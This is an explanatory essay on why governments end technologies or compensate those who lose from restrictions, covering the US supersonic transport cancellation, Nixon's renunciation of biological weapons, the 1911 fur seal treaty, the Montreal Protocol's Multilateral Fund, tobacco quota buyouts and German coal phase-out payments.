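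In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove all the programme's funding, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The programme survived because the House wanted to continue it and the funding was part of a bill for the whole Department of Transportation. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on $210 million. Opponents in the Senate then held up the bill, and the Senate shelved the compromise on 29 December, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023) recounts. Congress kept the programme going until the end of March, when each chamber would vote on it separately.

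The House rejected the SST on 18 March 1971 and the Senate on 24 March. The House had just begun to record each member's vote on amendments. Bell points out that members could no longer quietly support the aircraft while appearing opposed or neutral.

Eight weeks later the House reversed its decision, voting to restart development with the $85 million that a bill had set aside for winding up the project. The Harvard Crimson's *House Revives SST* reports that the leaders of both parties in the House backed the move, which won by 201 to 195 on a first vote and 201 to 197 on a second. Nixon congratulated the House and pledged again that the aircraft would not go into production until all environmental concerns had been satisfied, according to The American Presidency Project's *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*. The Senate rejected the funding a week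 later by a wider margin than in March.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For the SST | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | Remove all funds | 58 | 22 | Bell |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Remove $289.9 million | 41 | 52 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House | End funding, first vote | 204 | 217 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House | End funding, second vote | 204 | 215 | Voteview |
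| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore funds | 46 | 51 | Voteview |
| 12 May 1971 | House | Restart development, final vote | 201 | 197 | The Harvard Crimson |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Remove the money for restarting | 37 | 58 | Voteview |

HistoryNet gives the last vote as 58 to 39, but Voteview, Bell and a news report published two days later all have 58 to 37.

### Who fought for the SST

Nixon telephoned undecided members of the House the day before its March vote. George Meany, the head of the main American union federation, testified for the aircraft, and unions and manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements. Washington State's two senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, chaired committees that let them grant or withhold many favours. The Aerospace Industries Association argued that the government would recover its money once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft and would make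 about $1 billion more by the 500th sale. Representative Brooks objected in the Congressional Record (1971) that the contract promised repayment only if the SST met certain specifications, such as titanium construction.

Twenty-six airlines had ordered 122 SSTs, about two-fifths of the number needed to repay the government. HistoryNet reports that many airline executives decided they could not afford the plane as its price approached $40 million and air travel slumped. Airlines were already having trouble paying for the new subsonic Boeing 747. William Hildred, the director general of the airlines' international association, had warned that the SST's costs would cripple the industry and said he hoped not to live to see "the damn thing".

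According to HistoryNet, even Boeing and GE had doubts about the project, though they and their allies kept lobbying for it. By early April, Aviation Week (1971) reported that hopes were fading at both companies and that rumours of large sums to rescue the project were dying down. The House's vote in May revived a programme that its contractors had begun to give up on. Boeing was still defeated, since its hopes faded only after Congress had voted against the project. The airlines came closer to accepting the decision, because their support weakened while the outcome was still open.

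Halaby, who had done much to start the programme, later concluded that an American SST would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned". He wrote this knowing what had happened to fuel prices, which few people in 1971 could have predicted.

### How many jobs the cancellation cost

The advertisements promised 150,000 jobs, and other estimates went as high as 400,000. The economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future and thought creating 200,000 would take 10 to 15 years. Both sides could be roughly right, because the large numbers depended on full production, which the aircraft might never reach.

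Boeing's employment in Seattle fell from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 at the end of 1970, while the government was still funding the SST. After the Senate's vote that December, a company spokesman counted only 4,800 jobs in the city that depended on the project. Boeing had already cut nearly ten times that many there, mainly because airlines were not buying the 747 and its other aircraft. HistoryLink says that lost airline and military orders reduced Boeing's employment by 60,000 in the year after the 7,500 SST layoffs, but Bell's figures suggest that much of that fall came earlier.

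Ending the programme put about 13,000 people out of work across the country, including 1,600 at GE. These were serious losses, but the industry was already shrinking, and continuing the programme would have saved only a small share of the jobs that Seattle lost.

### Whether cost or the environment decided the votes

In early 1974 Bell wrote to 395 current and former members of Congress asking why they had voted as they did, and 114 sent useful replies. Consistent opponents of the SST mostly gave the environment as a main reason. Members who had switched from supporting it to opposing it more often cited its cost or other uses for the money. Some of them still hoped a private company would build it. John Rhodes, a senior House Republican, regretted having to vote against an aircraft he expected the country to build eventually.

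The members who switched to opposing the SST matter most, because the Senate's 22 opponents of December 1969 could not have won without them. Their answers suggest that cost was decisive, but the survey has weaknesses. Only nine of the 32 House members who had switched gave useful answers. By 1974 the energy crisis had also made an aircraft that burned so much fuel look like an especially bad investment. And politicians on both sides told Bell that environmental opposition had been crucial in Congress as a whole, even when they denied that it had influenced them.

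The timing does not settle the question either, because the funding request and the strength of the environmental movement both rose sharply between the Senate votes of 1969 and 1970. Bell concludes that neither objection would have been enough alone. This seems right, partly because the two were connected. A ban on supersonic flights over land would leave the SST with fewer routes, so airlines would need fewer aircraft. Quieter engines were available, but the designers had rejected them to save weight. Senator Hugh Scott, who supported the aircraft, told Bell that its economics deteriorated after concessions to environmental complaints. Shurcliff's campaign against the sonic boom therefore did much to weaken the business case, even for people who cared little about noise.

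By 1971 supporters were arguing that two prototypes could not harm the environment and would show whether a larger fleet might. Bell doubts that 100 hours of test flights could have answered the questions about the atmosphere. The argument also undermined the financial case, since the government would get its money back only if Boeing sold hundreds of aircraft.

### Why a subsidy is easier to end than a profitable product

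Congress stopped the SST by ending its subsidy. Boeing could legally have continued with private money, but the project depended on the government paying 90 per cent of the cost. Suppose an aircraft costs 1,000 to develop and will earn 600 in profit on later sales. If the government pays 90 per cent and asks for nothing back, the manufacturer spends 100 and comes out 500 ahead. Without the subsidy it loses 400. Ending the subsidy is enough to stop such a project, so the government needs neither inspectors nor proof of harm that would hold up in court. DuPont, by contrast, could sell CFCs at a profit until a law or its own decision stopped it.

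The rules of Congress also favour whoever wants to block something. Both chambers usually have to approve a subsidy every year, but they have to approve a ban only once. As an invented example, suppose a technology's supporters have a 70 per cent chance of winning any vote in either chamber, and the votes are independent. They keep the subsidy in a given year only if they win both votes, which has a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7). A ban passes only if they lose both, which has a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3). The real odds are less lopsided because the chambers bargain with each other, as they did in December 1970. But the SST's supporters kept it alive for years by winning every important vote, and a few losses could have ended it.

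A subsidy's cost to taxpayers is also easy to show. When the Department of Transportation sent every congressman a map of the contracts each state could expect, the economist George Eads prepared another for the Coalition, showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received in contracts. Opponents of a chemical have no such simple figure to show voters, because its harm is uncertain and its makers fund it themselves.

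Cancelling the programme had its own costs. *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper editorial of March 1971, put spending so far at $860 million and the eventual total at about $1.1 billion, once the government had settled its contracts and paid compensation. Brooks put the public investment in the full prototype programme at $1.3 billion. On these figures, cancellation saved only about $200 million. Supporters argued that it was wasteful to stop so near the end. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that money already spent was no reason to spend more, since the supporters' argument would be even stronger after another billion.

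In May the Senate approved about $155 million for the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to The Press. The House agreed to termination funds on 29 July, by 307 votes to 99 (Voteview). Many of those in favour had voted in May to revive the aircraft, so the termination funds were much less controversial than the cancellation itself.

### Concorde, the ban on booms and its reversal

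The American decision did not stop the other programmes. The Soviet Tu-144 and Concorde had both flown before Congress voted, and both went on to carry passengers, the Tu-144 for less than a year. Mary Goldring of The Economist told the Joint Economic Committee in 1970 that Britain would have left the Concorde project years earlier if it had considered only the cost. Britain stayed because of its treaty with France, the embarrassment of withdrawing and 60,000 jobs. Only the two countries' national airlines bought Concorde for regular service, and they retired it in 2003.

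Competition from Concorde had been the main reason for starting the American programme, and supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation if it gave up. The country kept that lead for decades, because airlines wanted large, economical aircraft like the 747 more than fast ones. The officials who doubted Concorde in 1969 had been right, and their doubts made it safer for the United States to stop alone. Congress would have faced much more pressure to restart the programme if a rival aircraft had made money.

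The cancellation left supersonic flight legal, but a rule against sonic booms that the FAA had proposed in April 1970 took effect in 1973. It barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission. By then no American manufacturer was building an aircraft that the rule would restrict, so it mainly affected Concorde, which had to slow down before it reached the coast.

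The ban lasted more than half a century, but it met a stronger challenge once an American company had a reason to oppose it. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that plans to build a new supersonic airliner, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 and reported that no boom reached the ground. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with noise limits, with a permanent standard due by June 2027.

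## A weapon its owner could do without: the US biological programme

Two months after overruling his reviewers on the SST, Nixon accepted the conclusions of another review and gave up biological weapons. Unlike the SST, these weapons already existed, and field trials had shown they could work. Officials doubted that a country with nuclear weapons had any use for them.

### A small programme with few defenders

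The United States began developing biological weapons in 1942. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the programme continued after the war because of bureaucratic momentum and fear of a secret attack. Fort Detrick in Maryland was the centre of research, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced and stored the weapons, and the army ran tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army Chemical Corps, a small specialist branch that also dealt with poison gas, carried out most of the programme.

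The Corps had little influence in the military. By 1969 biological research came under the Army Materiel Command, which developed and supplied equipment of every kind. The Corps had no seat on the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and his senior advisers discuss foreign and defence policy. When the NSC discussed biological weapons, the only officer present was General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Vincent McRae of the White House science office told colleagues that the military would probably choose these weapons only in rare circumstances.

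The programme was also cheap, with biological research costing around $20 million a year, less than a tenth of what the administration requested for the SST in 1970. Issues in Science and Technology describes an arsenal with large volumes of agents, but Wheeler told Nixon that the stockpile came to "pounds, not tons". A 1970 Pentagon inventory fits Wheeler's description, at least for lethal agents.

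### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism of them to grow. The request is among the declassified documents that Wampler (2001) collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed within ten days and ordered the review on 28 May. It was the first in over 15 years.

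Congress was already moving against both programmes. *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) reports that in mid-1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. Amendments to a defence bill in August restricted open-air tests and required the defence secretary to report on spending twice a year. The Pentagon was nevertheless late with its part of the study, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

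The president's scientific advisers had finished their own study that summer. They recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger their conclusions on 22 October and endorsed them. He wanted the president to publicise any such decision widely, because years of unclear policy had left the public cynical.

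Officials from the main agencies debated the options on 30 October. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full capability. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented them, had to explain what biological weapons could do that other weapons could not.

The Chiefs' main argument was that the weapons deterred a biological attack by making it possible to reply in kind. In Kissinger's summary of the objections, the United States would be slow to recognise such an attack and to organise a reply, and the reply would take time to have any effect. DuBridge later estimated that all this might take about a month. By then the country would probably have responded by other means.

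Vannoy also suggested that non-lethal agents could weaken an island's defenders before an invasion. He conceded that some people would die, possibly children, the elderly and the sick. McRae replied that the government had little data on how well the weapons would work even in that case. Kissinger asked whether everyone except the Chiefs rejected the island argument, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department thought there was a consensus for keeping only research.

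Vannoy's best argument was that if a strict treaty ever limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. But no such treaty existed, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) admitted that it had no information on Soviet plans for biological warfare.

On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon four options, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. The president could keep lethal and incapacitating weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, keep offensive and defensive research, or keep defensive research alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported defensive research alone, and Kissinger recommended it.

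Wheeler defended the programme when the NSC met the next day. He said that it cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that the Pine Bluff plant could start production in 30 days but would take two to three years to reactivate if closed. Later in the meeting he conceded much of his case by saying "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]". He added that the Chiefs would like a minimal defensive research programme, which was close to what everyone else was proposing.

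Laird wanted to renounce biological weapons partly to protect chemical ones. He told the meeting that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, and that the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence. He asked the government to stop treating the two as one subject.

On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified.

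*The Ban on Biological Weapons*, an army officer's thesis (Ramsden, 1971), reports that Laird later acknowledged that he had overcome opposition from the military chiefs. The Chiefs had not fought very hard for biological weapons, but when the October meeting turned to lethal chemical weapons, Vannoy said that they would fight to keep them.

### Matthew Meselson and the argument about cheap weapons

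Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited Fort Detrick in 1963 while working for a summer at the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalls that he asked the officer showing him round why the country made biological weapons, and that the officer said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

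Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to get rid of biological weapons. The United States could afford strategic weapons that most countries could not, so it gained from keeping such weapons expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that biological weapons add 2 units to the security of a country that already has nuclear weapons. If its programme leads three other states to acquire them, and each of those states reduces the first country's security by 1 unit, that country is 1 unit worse off than if it had never had them. The argument works only if other states would also give up biological weapons, or at least lose interest in them, after the United States did.

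Others had reached the same conclusion. Han Swyter, a former Pentagon adviser, told a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969 that the spread of these weapons would reduce American power. Wright thinks this concern may have been the decisive reason for the change of policy.

Meselson also had unusual access to the White House. He and Kissinger had been friends at Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building. Shortly before Nixon took office, they ran into each other at Boston's airport, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger passed it on to the president.

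The documents suggest that Meselson's argument had less influence than he remembers. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. But Kissinger left the point out of the arguments he listed for Nixon in November, and the minutes of the NSC meeting do not record anyone raising it. Kissinger may have mentioned it to Nixon in private. Meselson's influence on the next decision is easier to trace.

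### The extension to toxins

Toxins are poisons that come from living organisms but cannot reproduce, so officials could classify them as either chemical or biological. Nixon's announcement did not mention them. Members of Congress noticed, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered a second study.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to toxin weapons, however the toxins were made. Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemical synthesis, and the State Department wanted to give up all of them. The dispute was largely about principle. Kissinger's staff reported that the Chiefs thought only one of the existing toxins deserved further research, and the Pentagon admitted in a memorandum that the country could not yet synthesise toxins. Meselson thinks the Chiefs would have opposed giving up any weapon, however minor, because it would set a precedent.

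Kissinger favoured Laird's compromise, and Meselson guesses this was because he needed Laird's help on other matters. Meselson wrote a paper for Kissinger that quoted a Washington Post editorial: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" The editorial was wrong about nerve gas, since Nixon had renounced only its first use. But Kissinger later told Meselson that the passage on the president's credibility was the only part of the paper that mattered to Nixon. Nixon chose a complete ban, which the White House announced on 14 February 1970.

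### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Nixon's public explanation was that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, calls these reasons demonstrably false. Large trials in the 1960s had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably and could threaten whole cities, and none of those in the American arsenal spread from person to person. In the paper they prepared for the NSC, officials also described control of the weapons' effects as uncertain, but they conceded in a footnote that tests had shown that control was possible except in a strategic attack.

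A weapon can work in trials and still be of little use to its owner. The United States had said it would not use lethal biological weapons first, and Ramsden reports that the NSC judged them essentially first-use weapons, unsuited to retaliation. American policy had therefore already ruled out the situations in which they would have been most effective. Ramsden concludes that such practical problems were the overriding reason for the decision. He had to rely on unclassified material, much of it the administration's own public account, but officials made the same argument in secret minutes released later.

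Nuclear weapons made biological weapons look even less necessary. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked why the country would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. A group of experts that met in Massachusetts judged that biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. The group's conclusions, held in the Meselson CBW Archive, also show interest in a unilateral ban proposed by James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

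Public criticism explains the timing of Nixon's decision better than his choice of weapon. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after a nerve gas test (3,000 according to Tucker, over 6,000 according to Ramsden). The American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam also drew protests at home and at the United Nations. Most of this anger concerned chemicals, yet Nixon gave up biological weapons. Wright suggests that he was offering critics a compromise, renouncing the weapons with the least military value and keeping the ones he was using in Vietnam.

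Nixon clearly wanted credit for a step towards peace. He told the NSC that he wanted a positive public statement showing the right kind of leadership, and afterwards had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could never have achieved it. Thirty-five of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising the decision. Nixon would hardly have made the gesture if it had meant a large sacrifice. Neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests they did not feel they had given up much.

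These reasons seem to have worked together. Long before 1969, biological weapons were slow to take effect and the United States had nuclear weapons, so neither fact can explain why the programme ended when it did. Criticism led Laird to ask for a review, which identified the weapon the country could most easily do without.

### What the United States kept

If the United States gave up biological weapons because they were of little use to it, we would expect Nixon to have kept the weapons his advisers thought more useful. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the State Department, broadly fits that prediction.

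| Weapon | Its use to the United States in 1969 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Retaliation, though only the Joint Chiefs thought this worthwhile | Give them up and destroy the stocks |
| Toxins | Very little, though the Chiefs wanted to keep the option | Give them up in February 1970 |
| Incapacitating chemicals | One unreliable agent, with some hope of a better one | Renounce first use but continue research |
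| Lethal chemicals | Deterring a Soviet chemical attack | Renounce first use again but keep stocks for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Regular use in Vietnam | Keep using them |

Nuclear weapons were outside the review, and officials treated them throughout as the weapons that made others unnecessary.

Nuclear weapons could also substitute for chemical weapons, which complicates the comparison. Kissinger thought it inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. The NSC's paper listed the objection that nuclear and other arms were enough to deter the use of lethal chemicals. The same objection had helped to defeat the case for biological weapons.

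Unlike biological weapons, chemical weapons acted quickly enough for an army to use in retaliation, which would force the enemy to fight in the same cumbersome protective clothing as American troops. They also had much stronger support, since Laird, Wheeler and DuBridge all told Nixon that these weapons helped to deter an attack. The officials who valued a weapon generally defended it, so the case cannot show how much military value mattered apart from those officials' influence.

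The incapacitating chemicals suggest that officials' expectations also mattered, since low present value was apparently not enough to end a programme they thought might improve. The army had 49 tons of an agent that Vannoy admitted was not very good, but Nixon kept the research going because a better one might be useful.

In the inequality, the country's other weapons made S nearly as large as B, so the president needed very little in return for renunciation to look worthwhile. Good publicity and a chance of discouraging other countries were probably enough.

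Laird's plan to protect chemical weapons did not work as he hoped. In December 1969 he told the government to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it suggested a connection between the two that did not exist. Mauroni argues that Congress and others continued to link them, and that this held back the modernisation of chemical weapons. The United States made no chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987. The Joint Chiefs' fear of setting a precedent therefore had some basis, although chemical weapons had plenty of critics of their own.

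### New work for the laboratories

At the NSC meeting Nixon proposed moving some of the research to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). He said the government would still get the information it needed and that the move "relaxes the scientists". In July 1970 Laird sent him a plan to halve biological research to $10 million a year and transfer the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to HEW.

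Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research on Nixon's orders, as the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) recounts. The Pine Bluff plant became a national centre for toxicology, the study of how chemicals harm living things. The conversions kept expensive buildings in use and gave scientists civilian work that used their skills, but they offered much less to officers whose careers depended on the weapons.

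The army also kept its defensive work. Research on biological agents moved from the Army Materiel Command to the Army Surgeon General, so army doctors took over work that weapons developers had run. Research on crop diseases went to the Department of Agriculture. Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland continued to develop detectors and protective clothing, and Dugway went on testing with a smaller staff. By 1975 funding for chemical and biological research had fallen to its lowest level since the Second World War.

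Nixon's order left the boundary of defensive research vague. It allowed the government to study offensive uses where this was necessary to work out a defence. Wright points out that whether an experiment was permissible therefore depended on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely check. Officials had already struggled with this boundary in October, when Vannoy said that the country would need offensive weapons to test its defences. A Senate committee also found in 1975 that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins from the old programme despite the ban.

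### The path to the 1972 Convention

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Its draft left out chemical weapons, which the Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted to ban at the same time. Before the review ended, the United States could not easily support the draft either, because it would have prohibited weapons that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep. Kissinger observed in October that if the country was going to stop its programme anyway, it might as well back the treaty and get something in return.

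Nixon endorsed the draft's principles when he renounced the weapons, but the negotiations in Geneva stayed deadlocked until the spring of 1971. The Soviet Union then changed its position and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks the American renunciation may have played an important part in this change by showing that the United States was willing to negotiate.

Diplomats completed the Biological Weapons Convention in September 1971, and governments began signing it on 10 April 1972. It bans the development, production and possession of biological and toxin weapons, but it has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Even so, Tucker argues that many more states would probably have sought such weapons if the United States had kept its own. The Convention took effect in 1975, the year the United States finally ratified the Geneva Protocol.

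## Paying beneficiaries to stop

Nixon needed almost nothing in return for giving up biological weapons, and DuPont expected to profit from selling CFC substitutes. Many other beneficiaries lose money under a restriction. But if the restriction prevents harm greater than their losses, the people it protects can compensate them and still be better off.

Suppose a factory earns its owner 40 a year and does 100 a year of damage to its neighbours. If the neighbours pay the owner between 40 and 100 a year to close it, both sides are better off. But they also have to agree how to divide the gain of 60.

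### Compensation in theory and in fact

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still gain, whether or not they do. The test helps a government decide whether a restriction is worth having, but it is little help in predicting whether the beneficiary will accept it. A factory owner who loses 40 and receives nothing has good reason to oppose the restriction, however large the neighbours' gain. Only compensation the beneficiary expects to receive counts towards T, the side payment in the inequality.

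A government can offer a smaller payment T when its threat to regulate is more credible. In the earlier example, the firm would consent for a payment of 26 when the chance of an imposed rule is 0.3, but a payment of 2 is enough when the chance is 0.6.

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that private bargaining could solve such problems whoever held the legal rights. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours will pay it to close. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory would have to buy their permission, which costs more than its profit of 40. The factory closes either way, but the neighbours are richer if they hold the right.

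The argument assumes that the rights are clear and that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself called very unrealistic. A million neighbours would struggle to agree on a payment, since each would prefer the others to pay. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that someone must enforce the bargain, and no court can reliably do this between states. Side payments can help countries divide the gains from a treaty, but in Barrett's analysis they do almost nothing by themselves to make countries keep their promises.

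### The North Pacific fur seals

An early treaty on fur seals dealt with this problem unusually well. The seals spend much of the year at sea but breed on a few North Pacific islands, which in 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Hunters on land could select surplus males, but hunters at sea often killed pregnant females, and many of the animals they wounded escaped or sank. According to *North Pacific Sealing Convention*, the United States banned its citizens from sealing at sea in 1897 and proposed a conference, but Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign policy, declined to take part.

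An 1893 arbitration award had already forbidden American and British sealers from using firearms in the Bering Sea. Library and Archives Canada's *Commission to Investigate into and Report upon Claims* states that Japan was not bound by the award. Its sealers kept their guns and began to dominate the industry.

The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, signed in July 1911, banned commercial sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel. In return, the United States and Russia each promised 15 per cent of their annual catch on land to Canada and another 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which had a smaller herd, promised 10 per cent to each of the other three countries.

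The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, which it would recover later in skins. If it suspended the killing altogether, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, which it could also recover with interest. It owed nothing for a suspension if the herd had fallen below 100,000. Most of Canada's and Japan's compensation came from the herd, so both had a stake in its recovery. The four countries also made cheating difficult by refusing to import skins without an official mark.

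The American fur seal herd grew from about 200,000 to a peak of around 1.5 million in some 40 years, according to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961). FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* counts the treaty as a success and notes that it involved just four countries. UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* dates Japan's withdrawal, which ended the treaty, to October 1940.

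### The Multilateral Fund

Many more countries had to accept the Montreal Protocol. China and India expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay extra to solve a problem they had done little to cause, since rich countries had released most of the CFCs in the atmosphere. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to cover poorer countries' "incremental" costs, meaning the extra cost of complying minus any savings. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

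The Multilateral Fund makes these payments. The Fund says its budget rose from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. Its *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by the end of 2025 governments had pledged $5.14 billion, and the Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion. It also reports 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries by June 2026. Most of the money helped factories and repair shops change their equipment, but some of it paid producers to close. In 1999 the Fund agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to shut down their CFC production in stages.

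Developing countries have now stopped using CFCs. The Fund counts 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting production and consumption eliminated, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to the ozone layer. That is roughly $8,800 of approved money per tonne, though some of the money paid for work on HFCs and other activities.

The Fund also puts its cost at 7 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided. This rests on an estimate of 51.1 billion tonnes avoided between 1995 and 2021, which presumably depends on how fast CFC use would otherwise have grown. Elsewhere the Fund gives a figure of 2.2 billion tonnes, which would raise the cost to a still very low $1 to $2 a tonne.

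Barrett doubts that the payments alone explain the treaty's success. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the payments made it fairer to threaten poor countries with this penalty. But they also made enforcement harder in one respect, because rich countries now had to be held to their payments as well as to their own cuts.

That problem returned in November 2026, when governments met in Kigali to set the budget for 2027–2029. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total is 41 to 57 per cent of the panel's estimate. The Secretariat called the budget adequate, and the large carryover suggests that countries had been slow to use earlier funds.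 But countries that accepted limits on HFCs partly because they expected help now depend on how much donors are willing to give.

### Tobacco quotas and German lignite

A government that pays owners inside its borders can raise the money through taxes and enforce the agreement in court, but it still has to decide exactly what it is paying for.

From the 1930s, American law limited how much tobacco farmers could sell. This kept prices up and made the right to sell, called a quota, valuable. Many quota owners had stopped farming and rented their quotas to active growers. In October 2004 Congress abolished the system and compensated both groups. Owners received $7 for each pound of quota and growers $3, in instalments over ten years, so a farmer who owned and used a quota of 10,000 pounds received $100,000. The scheme cost about $10 billion, which cigarette manufacturers and importers paid through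 a levy based on their market shares.

The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007. Production fell by roughly a quarter in the first year but then partly recovered, because Congress had paid farmers to give up their quotas without requiring them to stop growing tobacco, and anyone could now grow as much as they liked.

The Senate's version of the bill combined the buyout with a power for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco products, so that tobacco states would be paid for accepting a restriction. The final law kept the payments but left out the regulation. Congress did not grant the power until 2009, nearly five years after promising the growers their money.

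Germany tied its payments to closure. A 2020 law required the country to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. The government agreed to pay €4.35 billion to the two main producers of electricity from lignite, a soft coal that emits a lot of carbon dioxide for the energy it yields. RWE, in the west, was to receive €2.6 billion and LEAG, in the east, €1.75 billion. The companies gave up their right to sue over the closures. In 2022 RWE agreed to finish by 2030 for no extra money. It is not clear whether the original payment was necessary.

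### Paying scientists instead of owners

Some hazards depend more on people's knowledge than on factories. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were earning very little, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying for civilian research in 1994. The program resembled the conversion of Fort Detrick, but its immediate purpose was to keep the scientists in their home countries.

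There is some evidence that Western grants helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less likely to consider it. But survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, and the grant programmes may have selected scientists who already preferred to work with the West.

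Identifying the right people was also difficult. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a similar scheme run by the US Department of Energy. More than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons. Supporting them may have helped Russian science but did little to stop the spread of weapons.

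### Why governments pay too much

A beneficiary usually knows better than the government what a restriction will cost, and it gains by exaggerating. In 1913, after the fur seal treaty, Canada set up a commission to divide Britain's compensation among Canadian sealers. According to Library and Archives Canada, most of the claims were for losses from the 1893 rules, not from the treaty that provided the money.

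Competitive bidding can reveal how much compensation owners will actually accept. Germany negotiated with the lignite companies, but for hard-coal power stations it held auctions in which each owner bid the payment it would accept to stop burning coal. In the first auction, in 2020, the government was willing to pay up to €165,000 per megawatt of capacity, but the winning bids averaged about €66,000. Auctions are harder to use when, as with lignite, there are only two large companies, each with its own mines, and the government wants both to close.

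When a restriction needs everyone's consent, each owner can also hold out for a larger share. Suppose closing five plants prevents harm worth 100, but only if all five close, and each owner needs 10 to break even. A fair settlement would leave everyone better off, but once four owners have accepted 10 each, the fifth can demand almost 60. If all five foresee this, none of them wants to sign early. Japan was in a similar position before the 1911 treaty, because its sealers gained from rules that bound other countries' sealers, and the treaty gave it the same share of American skins as Canada. When Congress ended tobacco quotas, it avoided this problem by abolishing them all at once and setting one price per pound.

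Governments may also pay to stop an activity that was about to end anyway. The North Pacific sealing fleet fell from a peak of 124 Canadian and American vessels in 1892 to four in 1911, according to KnowBC, an online reference on British Columbia. Compensation for that year's lost catch alone would have been small. The payments still made sense, because the sealers might have returned once the herd recovered.

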